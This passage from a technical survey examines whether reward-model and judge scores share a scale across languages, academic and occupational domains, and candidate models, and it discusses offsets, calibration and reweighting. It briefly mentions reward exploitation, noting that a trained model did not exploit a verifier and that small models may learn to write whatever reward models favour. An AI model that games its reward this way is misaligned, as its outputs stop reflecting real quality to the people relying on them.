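If scores differed across languages only because of NLL, the third regression would predict them no better than the first. It did significantly better in 15 of the 16 cases, though by very different amounts. For the Llama-based Skywork model on harder chat, NLL alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and NLL and language together explained 20.5%. For BTRM-Qwen, another of the reward models, on reasoning, the figures were 21.9% and 24.6%. Language therefore helps predict scores even after accounting for NLL. This could still be due to uncertainty, which NLL measures only roughly.

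Finally, they fitted a separate regression of score on NLL within each language. If uncertainty always raised scores, more surprising responses should score higher within a language, giving a positive slope. On reasoning and safety, the average slope was positive for all four reward models. On chat and harder chat, it was negative for three of the four. On harder chat, URM's slope was significantly negative in all 23 languages, while BTRM-Qwen's was significantly positive in all 23. Longer responses have a higher NLL, so some of these slopes may reflect how each model scores longer responses.

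Uncertainty often accompanies higher scores across languages, but the tests don't establish that it causes them, because none of them changes an evaluator's uncertainty while keeping the language and the response the same. Languages with less web text also differ from English in other ways, including their script, how many tokens they need and perhaps the quality of the translations. A developer who adds a new language should therefore measure its scores directly instead of predicting them from NLL.

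### What one offset per language can correct

The simplest correction Zhou and colleagues tried (one of several possible ones) subtracts a constant from all the scores in a language:

offset = average score in the language − average score over all languages.

If Hindi averages −13 and the overall average is −15, the correction lowers every Hindi score by 2, which has the same effect as raising the threshold for Hindi by 2. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates, in percentage points, before and after the correction.

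| Section | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Harder chat | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Average | 33.4 | 11.6 |

The average reduction over the 16 combinations was 60.9%. Zhou and colleagues calculated the offsets from the same responses they used to test them, so the correction would probably work somewhat less well on new responses. They also report that the correction removed 100% of the variance between the language averages, which it does by construction.

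The gap remains partly because scores still vary more in some languages than in others. After the correction, the standard deviation was 5.9 for English and 4.7 for Persian, Turkish and Hindi. Another reason is that language affected some responses more than others. On average, 18.8% of the remaining variation in scores came from responses that scored unusually high or low in particular languages. Mistakes in individual translations could also produce this pattern. Some of the gap may be chance. With only 100 responses per language and section, the highest and lowest of 23 acceptance rates would probably differ by several points even on a common scale.

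Any threshold that depends on identifying the language is also unreliable for text that mixes languages.

### Were the translations equally good?

The offset corrects the scores only if the responses are equally good in every language. Gureja and colleagues, who built M-RewardBench, report that they translated it with Google Translate, although Zhou and colleagues describe the translations as the work of professional translators. People then reviewed the translations, and Gureja's team removed prompts with several translation errors or with content that only works in English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon".

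For Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish, native speakers also chose the better of the two responses for a sample of prompts. After the filtering and some further refinement, their choices matched the original English labels in 94% to 98% of cases, up from 80% to 87%. Part of the increase came from discussing disagreements with the annotators. This suggests that the better response usually stayed better in translation, but it doesn't show that a response reads equally well in all 23 languages.

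Translation quality affects evaluators' accuracy. When Gureja and colleagues replaced a weaker translation system with Google Translate, accuracy rose by 1 to 3 percentage points. They didn't test human translations.

If machine translation is worse for lower-resource languages, the responses in those languages deserve lower scores, and the evaluators overrate them by more than the measured difference. But translation might also improve a bad response, for example by turning clumsy English into ordinary Hindi. The English responses are originals, so their low scores may partly reflect a difference between original and translated text. That wouldn't explain why Greek translations score higher than Italian ones. Translation quality alone seems unlikely to produce gaps of around 40 points, but it could easily make the offset for an individual language wrong.

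### Lower accuracy alongside higher scores

Gureja and colleagues found that every evaluator they tested had lower pairwise accuracy on average in other languages than in English. The average drop was about 3 percentage points for LLM judges and more than 8 for conventional reward models. Among the ten best evaluators, the average drop was about 6 points on chat, harder chat and safety, and 2 on reasoning. Averaged over all evaluators, accuracy was highest in Portuguese (68.7%) and lowest in Arabic (62.8%).

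This doesn't contradict the higher scores. Pairwise accuracy depends on how an evaluator ranks two responses in the same language, while Zhou and colleagues compared the scores of the same response in different languages. An evaluator can score Arabic responses too high and also rank them poorly.

The two results may have a common cause. Suppose a good answer has quality 3 and a bad one has quality 1, and English scores equal quality on average. The table shows two ways the Hindi scores could differ. The accuracies are calculated assuming that the noise in the score difference has a standard deviation of 1.5.

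| | Good answer | Bad answer | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 1 | 91% |
| Hindi, shifted up by 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 91% |
| Hindi with a flatter slope | 2.5 | 1.5 | 75% |

The bad Hindi answer scores 1.5 in both cases. Because Zhou and colleagues scored only rejected responses, their results alone can't distinguish a shift from a flatter slope. A flatter slope would explain the narrower spread of scores in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. It would also explain the lower accuracy outside English, but so would extra noise. Real evaluators may well combine a shift with a different slope, as the translation metrics in XQ-MEval did.

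If the Hindi scores are all shifted by the same amount, subtracting 0.5 corrects them. If they have a flatter slope, subtracting 0.5 corrects the bad answer's score but lowers the good answer's from 2.5 to 2. A filter with a threshold of 2.25 would then reject the good Hindi answer, which it accepted before the correction, while still accepting the same answer in English. A developer should therefore estimate the offset from good answers as well as bad ones, especially those that score near the threshold.

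### Cultural questions and mismatched languages

M-RewardBench uses the same questions in every language. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark whose questions depend on local culture. Its 8,576 prompts in ten languages cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and language use, such as idioms. As in most of RewardBench 2, the evaluator must give the highest score to the one suitable answer among four. The researchers created most of the wrong answers by giving language models information about a different culture.

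On average, evaluators did better in languages with more available data. Qwen3-235B, the best evaluator overall, was an exception, with 79.8% accuracy in Thai and 71.5% in English. INF-ORM, a reward model based on Llama, got 77.5% in English and 64.3% in Vietnamese. The questions differ by culture, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the questions are.

A second test in the same work is closer to a test of comparability. Zhang and colleagues kept 100 prompts per language in their original language and translated only the responses. They then compared each translated response's score with the score of the response in the prompt's language, using

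consistency = e^(−k · |difference in score|),

where k controls how quickly the result falls. With k = 1, a difference of 0.7 in either direction gives a consistency of about 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues tested five reward models and found that all of them were inconsistent for most prompt languages. One based on Qwen was most consistent when the prompts were in Chinese, while two based on Llama and Gemma leaned towards English. They suggest that reward models favour the languages most common in their base models' training data. This hypothesis is reasonable, but they compared only a few models and didn't vary the training data.

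This lean towards common languages is compatible with the higher scores for Hindi and Greek because the two experiments measure different things. When Zhou and colleagues translated a response into Hindi, its prompt was also in Hindi. In the CARB test, a translated response would answer a prompt in another language, and Zhang and colleagues note that this mismatch lowers the score. A reward model could penalise mismatches heavily and still score matched Hindi pairs higher than matched English ones.

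| Test | What changes | What stays the same | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Language of the prompt and response | Content | Level of the scores |
| Gureja and colleagues | The response | Prompt and language | Ranking within a language |
| Zhang and colleagues, accuracy | The response | Prompt and language | Ranking on cultural questions |
| Zhang and colleagues, consistency | Language of the response | Prompt and content | Effect of a language mismatch |

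A penalty for responding in a different language from the prompt can be appropriate, since most people who write in Hindi want an answer in Hindi. It is a problem if the user has asked for another language.

CARB accuracy also predicted how useful a reward model would be for training. When Zhang and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model, CARB accuracy explained more than 60% of the variation in the results on cultural tasks, while M-RewardBench accuracy explained less than 10%. But the training used a group-relative method, which cancels prompt offsets, so this doesn't show that reward models with high CARB accuracy are suitable for a global threshold.

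### Does multilingual training help?

Training on more languages can improve ranking, but if both responses in every pair are in the same language, the Bradley-Terry loss still allows any offset between languages' scores. Zhou and colleagues recommend balancing preference data across languages, among other remedies. Balanced data might change how the network generalises, but it wouldn't rule out an offset.

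Reward models trained on data in the target language don't always rank responses better than those trained on English. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate reward model on each version and tested it on a translation of RewardBench. The English-trained models were 3 to 6 percentage points more accurate in the other four languages than the models trained on those languages. With a Llama base model, English training raised accuracy on Chinese reasoning by 27 points compared with Chinese training, but lowered it on Chinese chat by 14. Flaws in the translated training data may explain some of the overall advantage of English training.

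*MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) trains models with 4 to 14 billion parameters to reason about a response before judging it, using 100,000 examples in 72 languages. The researchers generated the reasoning with a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. They kept an example only if that model gave the correct result in three settings: with English instructions and reasoning, with translated instructions and English reasoning, and with both in the target language. Training worked best when the examples were arranged from easiest to hardest. The models still performed best with English instructions and reasoning, though training also improved their reasoning in other languages.

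The MR3 models can rate single responses against written criteria as well as compare pairs. Such absolute ratings could in principle put scores from different languages on a common scale, but Anugraha and colleagues mainly report pairwise accuracy, which doesn't test whether they do. M-Prometheus also rates single responses and had multilingual training, yet its average scores varied more widely across languages than those of the other three judges.

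Newer evaluators have at least become better at ranking outside English. *CroCo* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B both beat the original M-RewardBench results.

### Newer tests of consistency

Several recent studies examine whether a judge reaches the same verdict on the same content in different languages. Fu and Liu found an average agreement of only about 0.3 across 25 languages, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), which summarises their work, reports that neither larger models nor multilingual pretraining improved the agreement.

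Current judges appear to do much better on questions with clear answers. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) compares verdicts on parallel answers in 22 languages with the verdicts on the English versions. Jev, a relatively cheap judge, had high agreement in high- and mid-resource languages, close to that of GPT-6.1. It fell further behind in most low-resource languages, though its agreement in Albanian was 96.8%. However, agreement doesn't measure the direction of the changes. If 10% of verdicts differ from the English ones, acceptance rates could differ by 10 points if the changes all go one way, or not at all if they cancel out.

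A judge can also be consistent between languages and wrong in all of them, so its scores still need to be compared with human judgments. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) surveys such comparisons. In one of them, an LLM judge agreed with people much less on Bengali and Odia than on other Indian languages, but its rankings of whole models were similar to human rankings (rank correlation 0.76). Such a judge may be good enough for a leaderboard but not for filtering individual Bengali answers.

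Unequal errors can also distort reinforcement learning. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (Zhou et al., 2026) measures a verifier's reliability separately for each language. It concludes that differences in reliability between languages bias a multilingual model during training more than the average reliability does. Group-relative training doesn't prevent this, because it can't cancel mistaken verdicts that affect only some of a prompt's responses.

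*When Languages Disagree* (2026) presents SEMJ, a method that trains a judge to reach the same verdict on equivalent inputs in different languages. It improved accuracy and consistency for several families of models. On a test in 11 languages, accuracy rose in every language, though less in high-resource ones. These results concern verdicts, so they don't show whether numerical scores became comparable across languages.

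*Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) adjusts numerical scores. Its reward measures how similar a response is to a reference answer, which may be in another language. Even exact translations got different similarity scores depending on the languages involved. To calibrate the reward during training, the researchers collected scores for each language pair from 30 translations, randomly mismatched texts and mismatched texts that looked similar. Using both matching and mismatched texts gives information about both ends of the scale, while an offset estimated only from rejected responses does not.

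## Testing scores across domains and carrying a calibration to new ones

Translation can keep the content of a response the same across languages, but not across domains. Tests across domains therefore compare different responses to different prompts, and researchers need some other reason to treat those responses as equally good.

### Abstracts from eight academic fields

In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models treat groups of people equally when the groups ask different questions. They defined eight groups by profession, using subject categories from the research repository arXiv: physics, mathematics, computer science, economics, electrical engineering, system science, quantitative biology and quantitative finance. For each field, they collected 2,000 papers that belonged to no other category. Each prompt asks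 for an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the response is the paper's real abstract. The researchers assume that the abstracts are of equal quality across fields because experts wrote them all. They therefore call a reward model fair if its average scores are about equal across fields.

None of the eight reward models met this standard. Every model's scores differed significantly between fields overall, and in 23 to 26 of the 28 pairs of fields. With 2,000 abstracts per field, though, even small gaps are statistically significant. The reported test statistics imply that the share of variation in scores explained by field ranges from about 3% for ArmoRM to about 18% for a Mistral-based model.

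Song and colleagues also divide the gap between the highest and lowest field by the model's overall average score. The result is 10% for ArmoRM, 12% for Nemotron-4-340B and 263% for a Tulu model, and they conclude that the best reward models are also fairer. This measure is unreliable because reward scores have no natural zero. If two fields average 1 and 1.5, the gap is 40% of the overall average. Adding 10 to every score cuts that to 4% without changing how any two abstracts compare. One model got −112% because its average score was negative. Relative to the spread of scores within fields, Nemotron's differences between fields were the second largest of the eight models.

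Calling the differences "unfair" assumes that the abstracts are of equal quality across fields, which the researchers did not measure. Experts wrote the abstracts, so most are probably correct and coherent. But the reward model rates how well an abstract answers a request that contains only a title, and titles may reveal more of the content in some fields than in others. Abstracts may also differ in length and detail by field.

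Nemotron's field averages correlated at 0.82 to 0.99 with those of five other models. Song and colleagues suspect a systematic bias with a common origin, but real differences in quality would produce the same agreement. The correlation of −0.74 between Nemotron and Eurus-RM-7b is better evidence of a mismatch. Two models that rank the fields in roughly opposite orders can't both be measuring quality alone, although we can't tell from the scores which is wrong.

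The researchers worry that reinforcement learning could pass the unfairness on to a language model. But a shift between fields acts as a prompt offset, so it would do more harm in a filter with a global threshold than in reinforcement learning. The filter would remove too many training examples from the low-scoring fields.

### Judges and workers in 307 occupations

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) used human ratings instead of an assumption. In a survey, workers rated AI-written responses to tasks from an occupation they had experience in. The scale ran from 1 to 9, and a rating of 7 or more meant that a manager could use the response without edits. The paper compared 4,501 of these ratings with the scores of 33 judges, each a different combination of model, prompt and settings.

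The judges ranked responses to the same task only a little better than chance. With ties counted as half correct, their median pairwise accuracy was 63% and the highest was 66%. A simple regression on the words in the response, trained on 36,649 other ratings from the survey, reached 64%.

The judges' acceptance rates differed far more, from 3% to 98%, while workers accepted 61% of the responses. Claude Opus 4.7 and a fine-tuned Qwen judge had almost the same pairwise accuracy (59.5% and 59.6%), but Opus accepted 3% of the responses and the Qwen judge 90%. A judge could also match the workers' average score closely without matching their acceptance rate. GPT-OSS-120B's average was only 0.12 points higher than theirs, but its scores bunched near the threshold and it accepted 78%.

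Pairwise accuracy was a poor guide for choosing a judge to estimate acceptance rates. In repeated trials, Lyu and Thompson chose a judge on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. The judge with the highest pairwise accuracy missed the workers' acceptance rate by 10.5 percentage points on average. Choosing the judge that best matched the workers' acceptance rate instead reduced the error to 5.8 points and lowered pairwise accuracy by only about 2 points.

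Much of this mismatch comes from judges that are harsh or lenient about everything, which a developer could correct by choosing a different threshold for each judge. When a pool spans occupations, a harder problem is whether a judge is harsher on some occupations than on others, and the evidence on this is limited. Workers accepted most of the responses in 69% of the 307 occupations with enough ratings. GPT-OSS and the fine-tuned Qwen judge each disagreed with the workers' majority in about 31% of occupations, no better than a rule that calls every occupation acceptable.

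These judges may miss real differences between occupations, but the ratings may also be too noisy to show them. Each response had only one rating. When Lyu and Thompson split the raters in each occupation into random halves, the two halves' averages had a correlation of only 0.05. The study is strong evidence that judges and workers use different scales, but it can't show which occupations a particular judge underrates.

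In one experiment relevant to comparisons between prompts, the fine-tuned Qwen judge first scored each response separately, then scored all the responses to a task together, usually five, after seeing a worked example. The second method raised pairwise accuracy from 59.6% to 65.8%, but the correlation with the workers' average ratings fell from 0.22 to 0.10 for tasks and from 0.25 to 0.09 for occupations. The share of score variation between tasks fell from 29.5% to 11.8%.

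A judge that sees five responses side by side may rate them relative to one another, so a good set and a bad set could get similar scores. This would be like subtracting each prompt's average score, which made pooled selection worse in the Poolwise experiments. The result held on a second set of tasks and workers, but four models without the fine-tuning showed no clear drop, so it may not apply to judges in general.

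Lyu and Thompson also calibrated the judges' scores to the workers' ratings. This removed almost all of the average bias, but the calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Applying the threshold of 7 to the calibrated scores still gave acceptance rates that differed from the workers' by a median of 10.7 points, because predictions of an average rating vary less than individual ratings. Calibrating the probability of acceptance directly cut the error to 0.1 points or less, but giving every response the same probability worked just as well.

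### Verifiers in 14 subjects

Questions with known answers allow a larger comparison. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained verifiers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14 subjects from law to engineering. The study built outcome verifiers, which score a solution as a whole, and process verifiers, which score every step and combine the results. Each type had two versions, one that outputs a number directly and one that writes a critique first.

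Most of the results concern ranking. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 solutions to each question, and each verifier picked one. A random pick was correct 50% of the time and the most common answer 57%. The outcome verifier that writes critiques reached 70%, and the other three reached 64% to 66%. Training on all 14 subjects instead of one helped the two verifiers without critiques a lot and the two with critiques only a little. The verifiers only compared solutions to the same question, so these results don't show whether scores from different subjects share a scale.

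One test did depend on the scale, because Lee and colleagues used the same threshold, a score of 0.5, to accept solutions in every subject. They calculated F1, which combines the share of accepted solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that are accepted. Outcome verifiers did better than process verifiers. But differences in F1 between subjects wouldn't show whether the subjects share a scale, because F1 also depends on the share of solutions that are correct. A verifier that wrongly rejects 10% of correct solutions and wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect ones has an F1 of 0.90 if half the solutions are correct, and 0.78 if a fifth are.

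The researchers' explanation for the weaker process verifiers suggests one way scores could become mismatched between subjects. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the errors in step scores, a process verifier's expected squared error (in the logarithm of the score) grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome verifier's error need not grow. For example, if a process verifier gives each step of a correct solution 0.98 and multiplies the scores, a 5-step solution scores 0.90 and a 30-step solution 0.55. In the main experiments they used the lowest step score instead of the product, but the lowest score also tends to fall as solutions get longer. A subject whose solutions need more steps could therefore get lower scores even if just as many of them are correct.

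### When the mix of inputs changes

A developer who has calibrated an evaluator on some domains will often want to use it on others. The simplest case is covariate shift, in which the new domain has a different mix of inputs but the chance that any given input is correct stays the same. If x stands for a prompt together with its response, and Y is 1 for a correct response, this means

p_new(x) ≠ p_old(x), but P_new(Y = 1 | x) = P_old(Y = 1 | x).

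Calibration can fail even in this case. Suppose a verifier gives a score of 0.7 to 1,000 answers in the audit set. Half of them are short, and 90% of the short ones are correct. The other half are long, and 50% of those are correct. The share correct is

0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.70,

so the score is calibrated. In the new domain, only 10% of the answers that score 0.7 are short, and the share correct is

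0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.54.

Short and long answers are each as likely to be correct as before, but an answer scored 0.7 now has a 54% chance of being correct. The calibration fails because the verifier gives the same score to answers with different chances of being correct. If it had scored the short answers 0.9 and the long ones 0.5, the scores would have stayed calibrated when the mix changed.

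The standard remedy is to weight each audit item by how much more common its kind is in the new domain:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

Short answers get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and long answers a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The audit set has 450 correct short answers and 250 correct long ones, so the weighted share correct is

(0.2 · 450 + 1.8 · 250) / (0.2 · 500 + 1.8 · 500) = 540 / 1,000 = 0.54.

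This figure is right for the new domain and required no new correctness labels. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove more generally that under covariate shift, the weighted average of any loss on the old domain equals its ordinary average on the new one, as long as every kind of input in the new domain also occurs in the old one. A developer can therefore fit a calibration for the new domain using weighted old data.

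Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few items count for a lot and the rest for little. The effective sample size measures the loss:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (500 · 0.2² + 500 · 1.8²) ≈ 610.

The 1,000 weighted answers are about as informative as 610 unweighted ones. If only 50 of the 1,000 audit answers had been long, each long answer would have a weight of 18, and the effective sample size would be about 62.

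### Where weighting fails

Weighting can't help with inputs that the audit set lacks. If the new domain contains computer code and the audit set has none, p_old(x) is zero for code, and we can't estimate how often code with a given score is correct by reweighting essays.

Afrin and Shihab encountered this problem when they carried calibrations between eight domains, including mathematics, code, summaries and factual questions. To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to predict from a question's text whether it came from the old domain or the new one. Old items got more weight the more they resembled new ones. But the classifier usually separated the two domains perfectly, so all the old items looked about equally unlike the new ones. After rescaling, their weights were nearly equal, and weighting changed almost nothing.

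The effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, but a high value is reassuring only if the domains overlap, so a developer should also check how easily a classifier can separate them. In a simulation where the domains did overlap, the same method reduced the average squared error of the probabilities from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as using the true weights did.

Weighting also fails if the standard of correctness changes between domains. If a number without units counts as correct in the mathematics audit but incorrect in an engineering exam, no weighting of the mathematics labels can account for the difference.

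Without labels from the new domain, a developer can't even detect such a change. Afrin and Shihab show this with a simple case in which all the answers in the new domain look alike and get the same score. In one version of the domain 25% of the answers are correct, and in another 75% are. Unlabelled data looks the same in both versions, so any method that relies on it must give the answers the same probability of being correct in both. That probability will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

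Comparing the domains' overall accuracy isn't enough either. Suppose a judge scores half the answers 0.25 and the other half 0.75. If the scores are calibrated, 50% of the answers are correct. If instead the answers scored 0.25 are correct 75% of the time and those scored 0.75 are correct 25% of the time, 50% are still correct, but every score is off by 0.5. In the experiments, the accuracy gap between two domains correlated only 0.25 with how badly a carried-over calibration did, and the interval included zero.

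A few labels from the new domain helped more. Afrin and Shihab measured how often calibration made a judge's probabilities worse. Platt scaling, which fits a slope and a constant to the log-odds of the score, did so 34% of the time when they fitted it on another domain and 12% of the time when they used 16 labels from the new one. For temperature scaling, which fits only the slope, the rates were 13% and 9%. Each domain had only 40 questions and most of the judges were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

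### From easy tasks to hard ones

The Poolwise thresholds carried over poorly between datasets. Such failures are likely when the new task is harder, because a lower base rate of correct answers means more of the accepted answers are wrong. *SCOPE* (2026) lets an LLM judge decline to compare two responses when it is uncertain, with a threshold meant to keep errors below 10% of the verdicts it gives. A threshold set on RewardBench produced error rates of up to 20% on harder benchmarks. Thresholds set on the harder benchmarks were stricter than necessary on RewardBench, with error rates of 3.5% to 6.7%.

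*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) tests a method that certifies the opening steps of a solution as free of errors, with a target of at most 5% mistaken certificates. When the method was calibrated on arithmetic and tested on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, 14.8% of certificates were mistaken. When it was calibrated on GSM8K and tested on arithmetic, 5.1% were mistaken.

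The largest of these tests, in *Certified by Abstention* (2026), applies verifier thresholds set on GSM8K to other reasoning tasks, in 72 combinations of model, task and score type. In 45 of these, accepting every answer would have exceeded the target error rate, and the error rate with the thresholds still exceeded it in 40. The thresholds met the target in all of the other 27, but this is weak evidence that they transfer, because accepting every answer would have met it too. The error rate among accepted answers was typically 94% of the rate among all answers, so the thresholds lowered the error rate only slightly.

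### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of unfamiliar texts and unfamiliar summaries on a small reward model. They started with English texts and pairs of summaries, then translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The table gives the average pairwise accuracy and expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and how often they are right.

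| Text (prompt) | Summaries (responses) | Pairwise accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses reduced performance more than unfamiliar prompts did. Even replacing the prompt with random words lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected, perhaps because the model could judge much of a summary's quality from the summary alone. Both measures depend only on score differences within a prompt, so they can't reveal a shift. Reward models may need the prompt more when comparing responses across prompts, as those in the Poolwise experiments did.

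LeVine and colleagues also replaced, inserted or deleted random words in the responses. With a few changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on the original English. That improvement has little practical value, because a model whose accuracy is near chance is well calibrated if its confidence is also low. The researchers also acknowledge that the original preference may no longer hold once most of the words are random.

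They then tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the reward scores alone, using the formula −ln(e^r₁ + e^r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses. The formula correctly identified which of two inputs was unfamiliar 63% of the time for translated prompts and 73% for translated responses, where 50% is chance. Unlike pairwise accuracy, the formula depends on the level of the scores, so a prompt offset could make a familiar input look unfamiliar.

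### A calibration checked on a new model during training

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested whether a calibration holds for a model whose answers were not used to fit it. Their 26-billion-parameter verifier outputs the probability that a final answer is correct, without seeing the reference answer. They calibrated it with Platt scaling on 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems by four models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They then kept the calibration fixed and used the verifier's output as the reward for training a fifth model, Qwen3-1.7B. A separate program checked every answer against the reference, so they could measure calibration as the model changed during training.

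Over 25,600 answers, the calibration error was 0.074. A judge built on the same language model, with the same prompt and calibration labels, had an error of 0.141. It took its probability from the model's ordinary next-token output, whereas the verifier had an output layer trained for decisions. The verifier's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below true accuracy throughout training, so the model being trained didn't learn to exploit it. This is good evidence that a calibration can carry over to another model's answers within one subject, though a much stronger model could be a harder test.

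The calibration carried over less well to hard problems. In a second experiment, on 1,758 problems that Qwen had solved in at most three of eight attempts, the average reward was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Different base rates may explain both this result and the one on the full set of problems. In the calibration data, 36% of the answers were correct. Qwen probably did better than that on the full set, where the scores were slightly too low, and it did much worse on the hard problems, where they were too high. The verifier still separated correct from incorrect answers well on the hard problems, so the main fault was in the scale of its scores.

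The benefit of better calibration for training is less clear. Qwen's accuracy on MATH500, a standard mathematics test, rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the verifier and to 75.5% with the less calibrated judge. The 1.3-point gap between the two results is within the noise of a single run. The training method was group-relative, so it cancelled any prompt offsets.

Agnihotri and Kapoor also applied the mathematics calibration to four other domains and checked it against labelled answers. The table shows the verifier's calibration error.

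| Domain | No calibration | Mathematics calibration | 100 labels from the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.096 | 0.074 | not reported |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.086 | 0.075 | not reported |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.075 |
| Code (MBPP+) | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.090 |

The mathematics calibration helped in all four domains, but code scores remained poorly calibrated until the researchers used labels for code. For the less calibrated judge, however, the mathematics calibration increased the error in every domain, including from 0.199 to 0.300 on IFEval. Whether a calibration carries over therefore depends on the evaluator as well as the domains.

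The remaining differences matter for a global threshold. Among answers that the verifier scored above 0.9 before calibration, 94% were correct on MMLU-Pro and 91% on IFEval, but only 76% on GPQA and 74% on code. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model that reads code without running it can't predict every failure in a hidden test. If so, developers can learn from code labels to trust high scores less, but the labels can't help the verifier predict which programs will fail.

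## Testing scores across the models that wrote the candidates

Agnihotri and Kapoor's verifier stayed fairly well calibrated on mathematics answers from a new model, but other evaluators score candidates from different models unequally. An evaluator may overrate a particular model, favour text from its own model family, or miss a strong model's errors more often than a weak model's. These biases can distort both best-of-n selection over several models and decisions based on a global threshold.

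### Overrated models

To find overrated models, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, compared reward scores with human votes. Five reward models scored answers from 24 language models to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a widely used set of instructions. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, which turns them into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the expected win rate of model O against model R:

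P(O) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O) / 400)).

Models with higher Elo ratings generally got higher reward scores, but there were exceptions. The clearest was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model that its developers had trained further on preference pairs. Its rating was 1216 and GPT-4o-mini's was 1273, so its expected win rate against GPT-4o-mini was about 42%. The scores from a Llama-based Skywork reward model implied a win rate of about 79%, calculated by averaging the sigmoid of the score difference over prompts.

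Zhu and colleagues express this gap as a mismatch degree:

mismatch degree = |implied win rate − expected win rate| / max(expected win rate, 1 − expected win rate).

For Skywork, this is (0.79 − 0.42) / 0.58, or about 0.64. Three of the other four reward models had values between 0.51 and 0.55, and BTRM-Qwen had 0.16.

Gemma may not be an isolated case. When the researchers scored all 228 models with answers on AlpacaEval, many small preference-optimised models ranked near the top. Most of these have no Elo rating, so we can't check whether the high scores are warranted. These models may rank highly because developers often use reward models to label the pairs for preference optimisation, which would teach a language model to write whatever reward models score highly.

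CHARM corrects the mismatch by adding an offset Δ to all of the overrated model's scores. The offset is the number that brings the average implied win rate to the expected one:

average of sigmoid(s_O + Δ − s_R) = P(O),

where s_O and s_R are the scores of the two models' answers to the same prompt. Suppose Gemma scored exactly 1.32 higher than GPT-4o-mini on every prompt. The implied win rate would be sigmoid(1.32), or 79%. A win rate of 42% requires a difference of −0.32, so Δ would be −1.64.

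The researchers then collected answers from both models to 20,000 prompts, labelled the answer with the higher corrected score as preferred, and trained the reward model on these pairs. As a control, they trained a second copy on pairs labelled with the original scores. The table shows average accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with subtle errors and varied styles.

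| Reward model | Mismatch degree | Before training | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.64 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 0.55 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| RM-Mistral | 0.53 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GRM | 0.51 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| BTRM-Qwen | 0.16 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

The correction added an average of 0.6 points over the control. The largest gain was in chat, where Skywork's accuracy rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. Its mismatch degree for Gemma and GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.64 to 0.03, and its implied win rates also moved closer to the Elo predictions for two models not used in the correction. This improvement for other models is the main advantage of retraining over subtracting the offset, which would help only with answers from Gemma. Retraining probably works by weakening Skywork's preference for certain styles, since the corrected labels favoured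 emojis and bold text much less often.

The corrected reward model was also more useful for training. Zhu and colleagues used each version of Skywork to label preference pairs, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on them. Labels from the corrected version raised Qwen's scores on an instruction-following test by 0.9 to 2.8 points, depending on how strictly the test was scored, while labels from the original barely changed them.

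The labelling step can still produce the wrong win rate, because the offset matches an average probability while each label records only a winner. In the example with a constant difference, the corrected difference is −0.32 on every prompt, so GPT-4o-mini would win every pair instead of 58% of them. Real score differences vary between prompts, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

### Is Elo the right standard?

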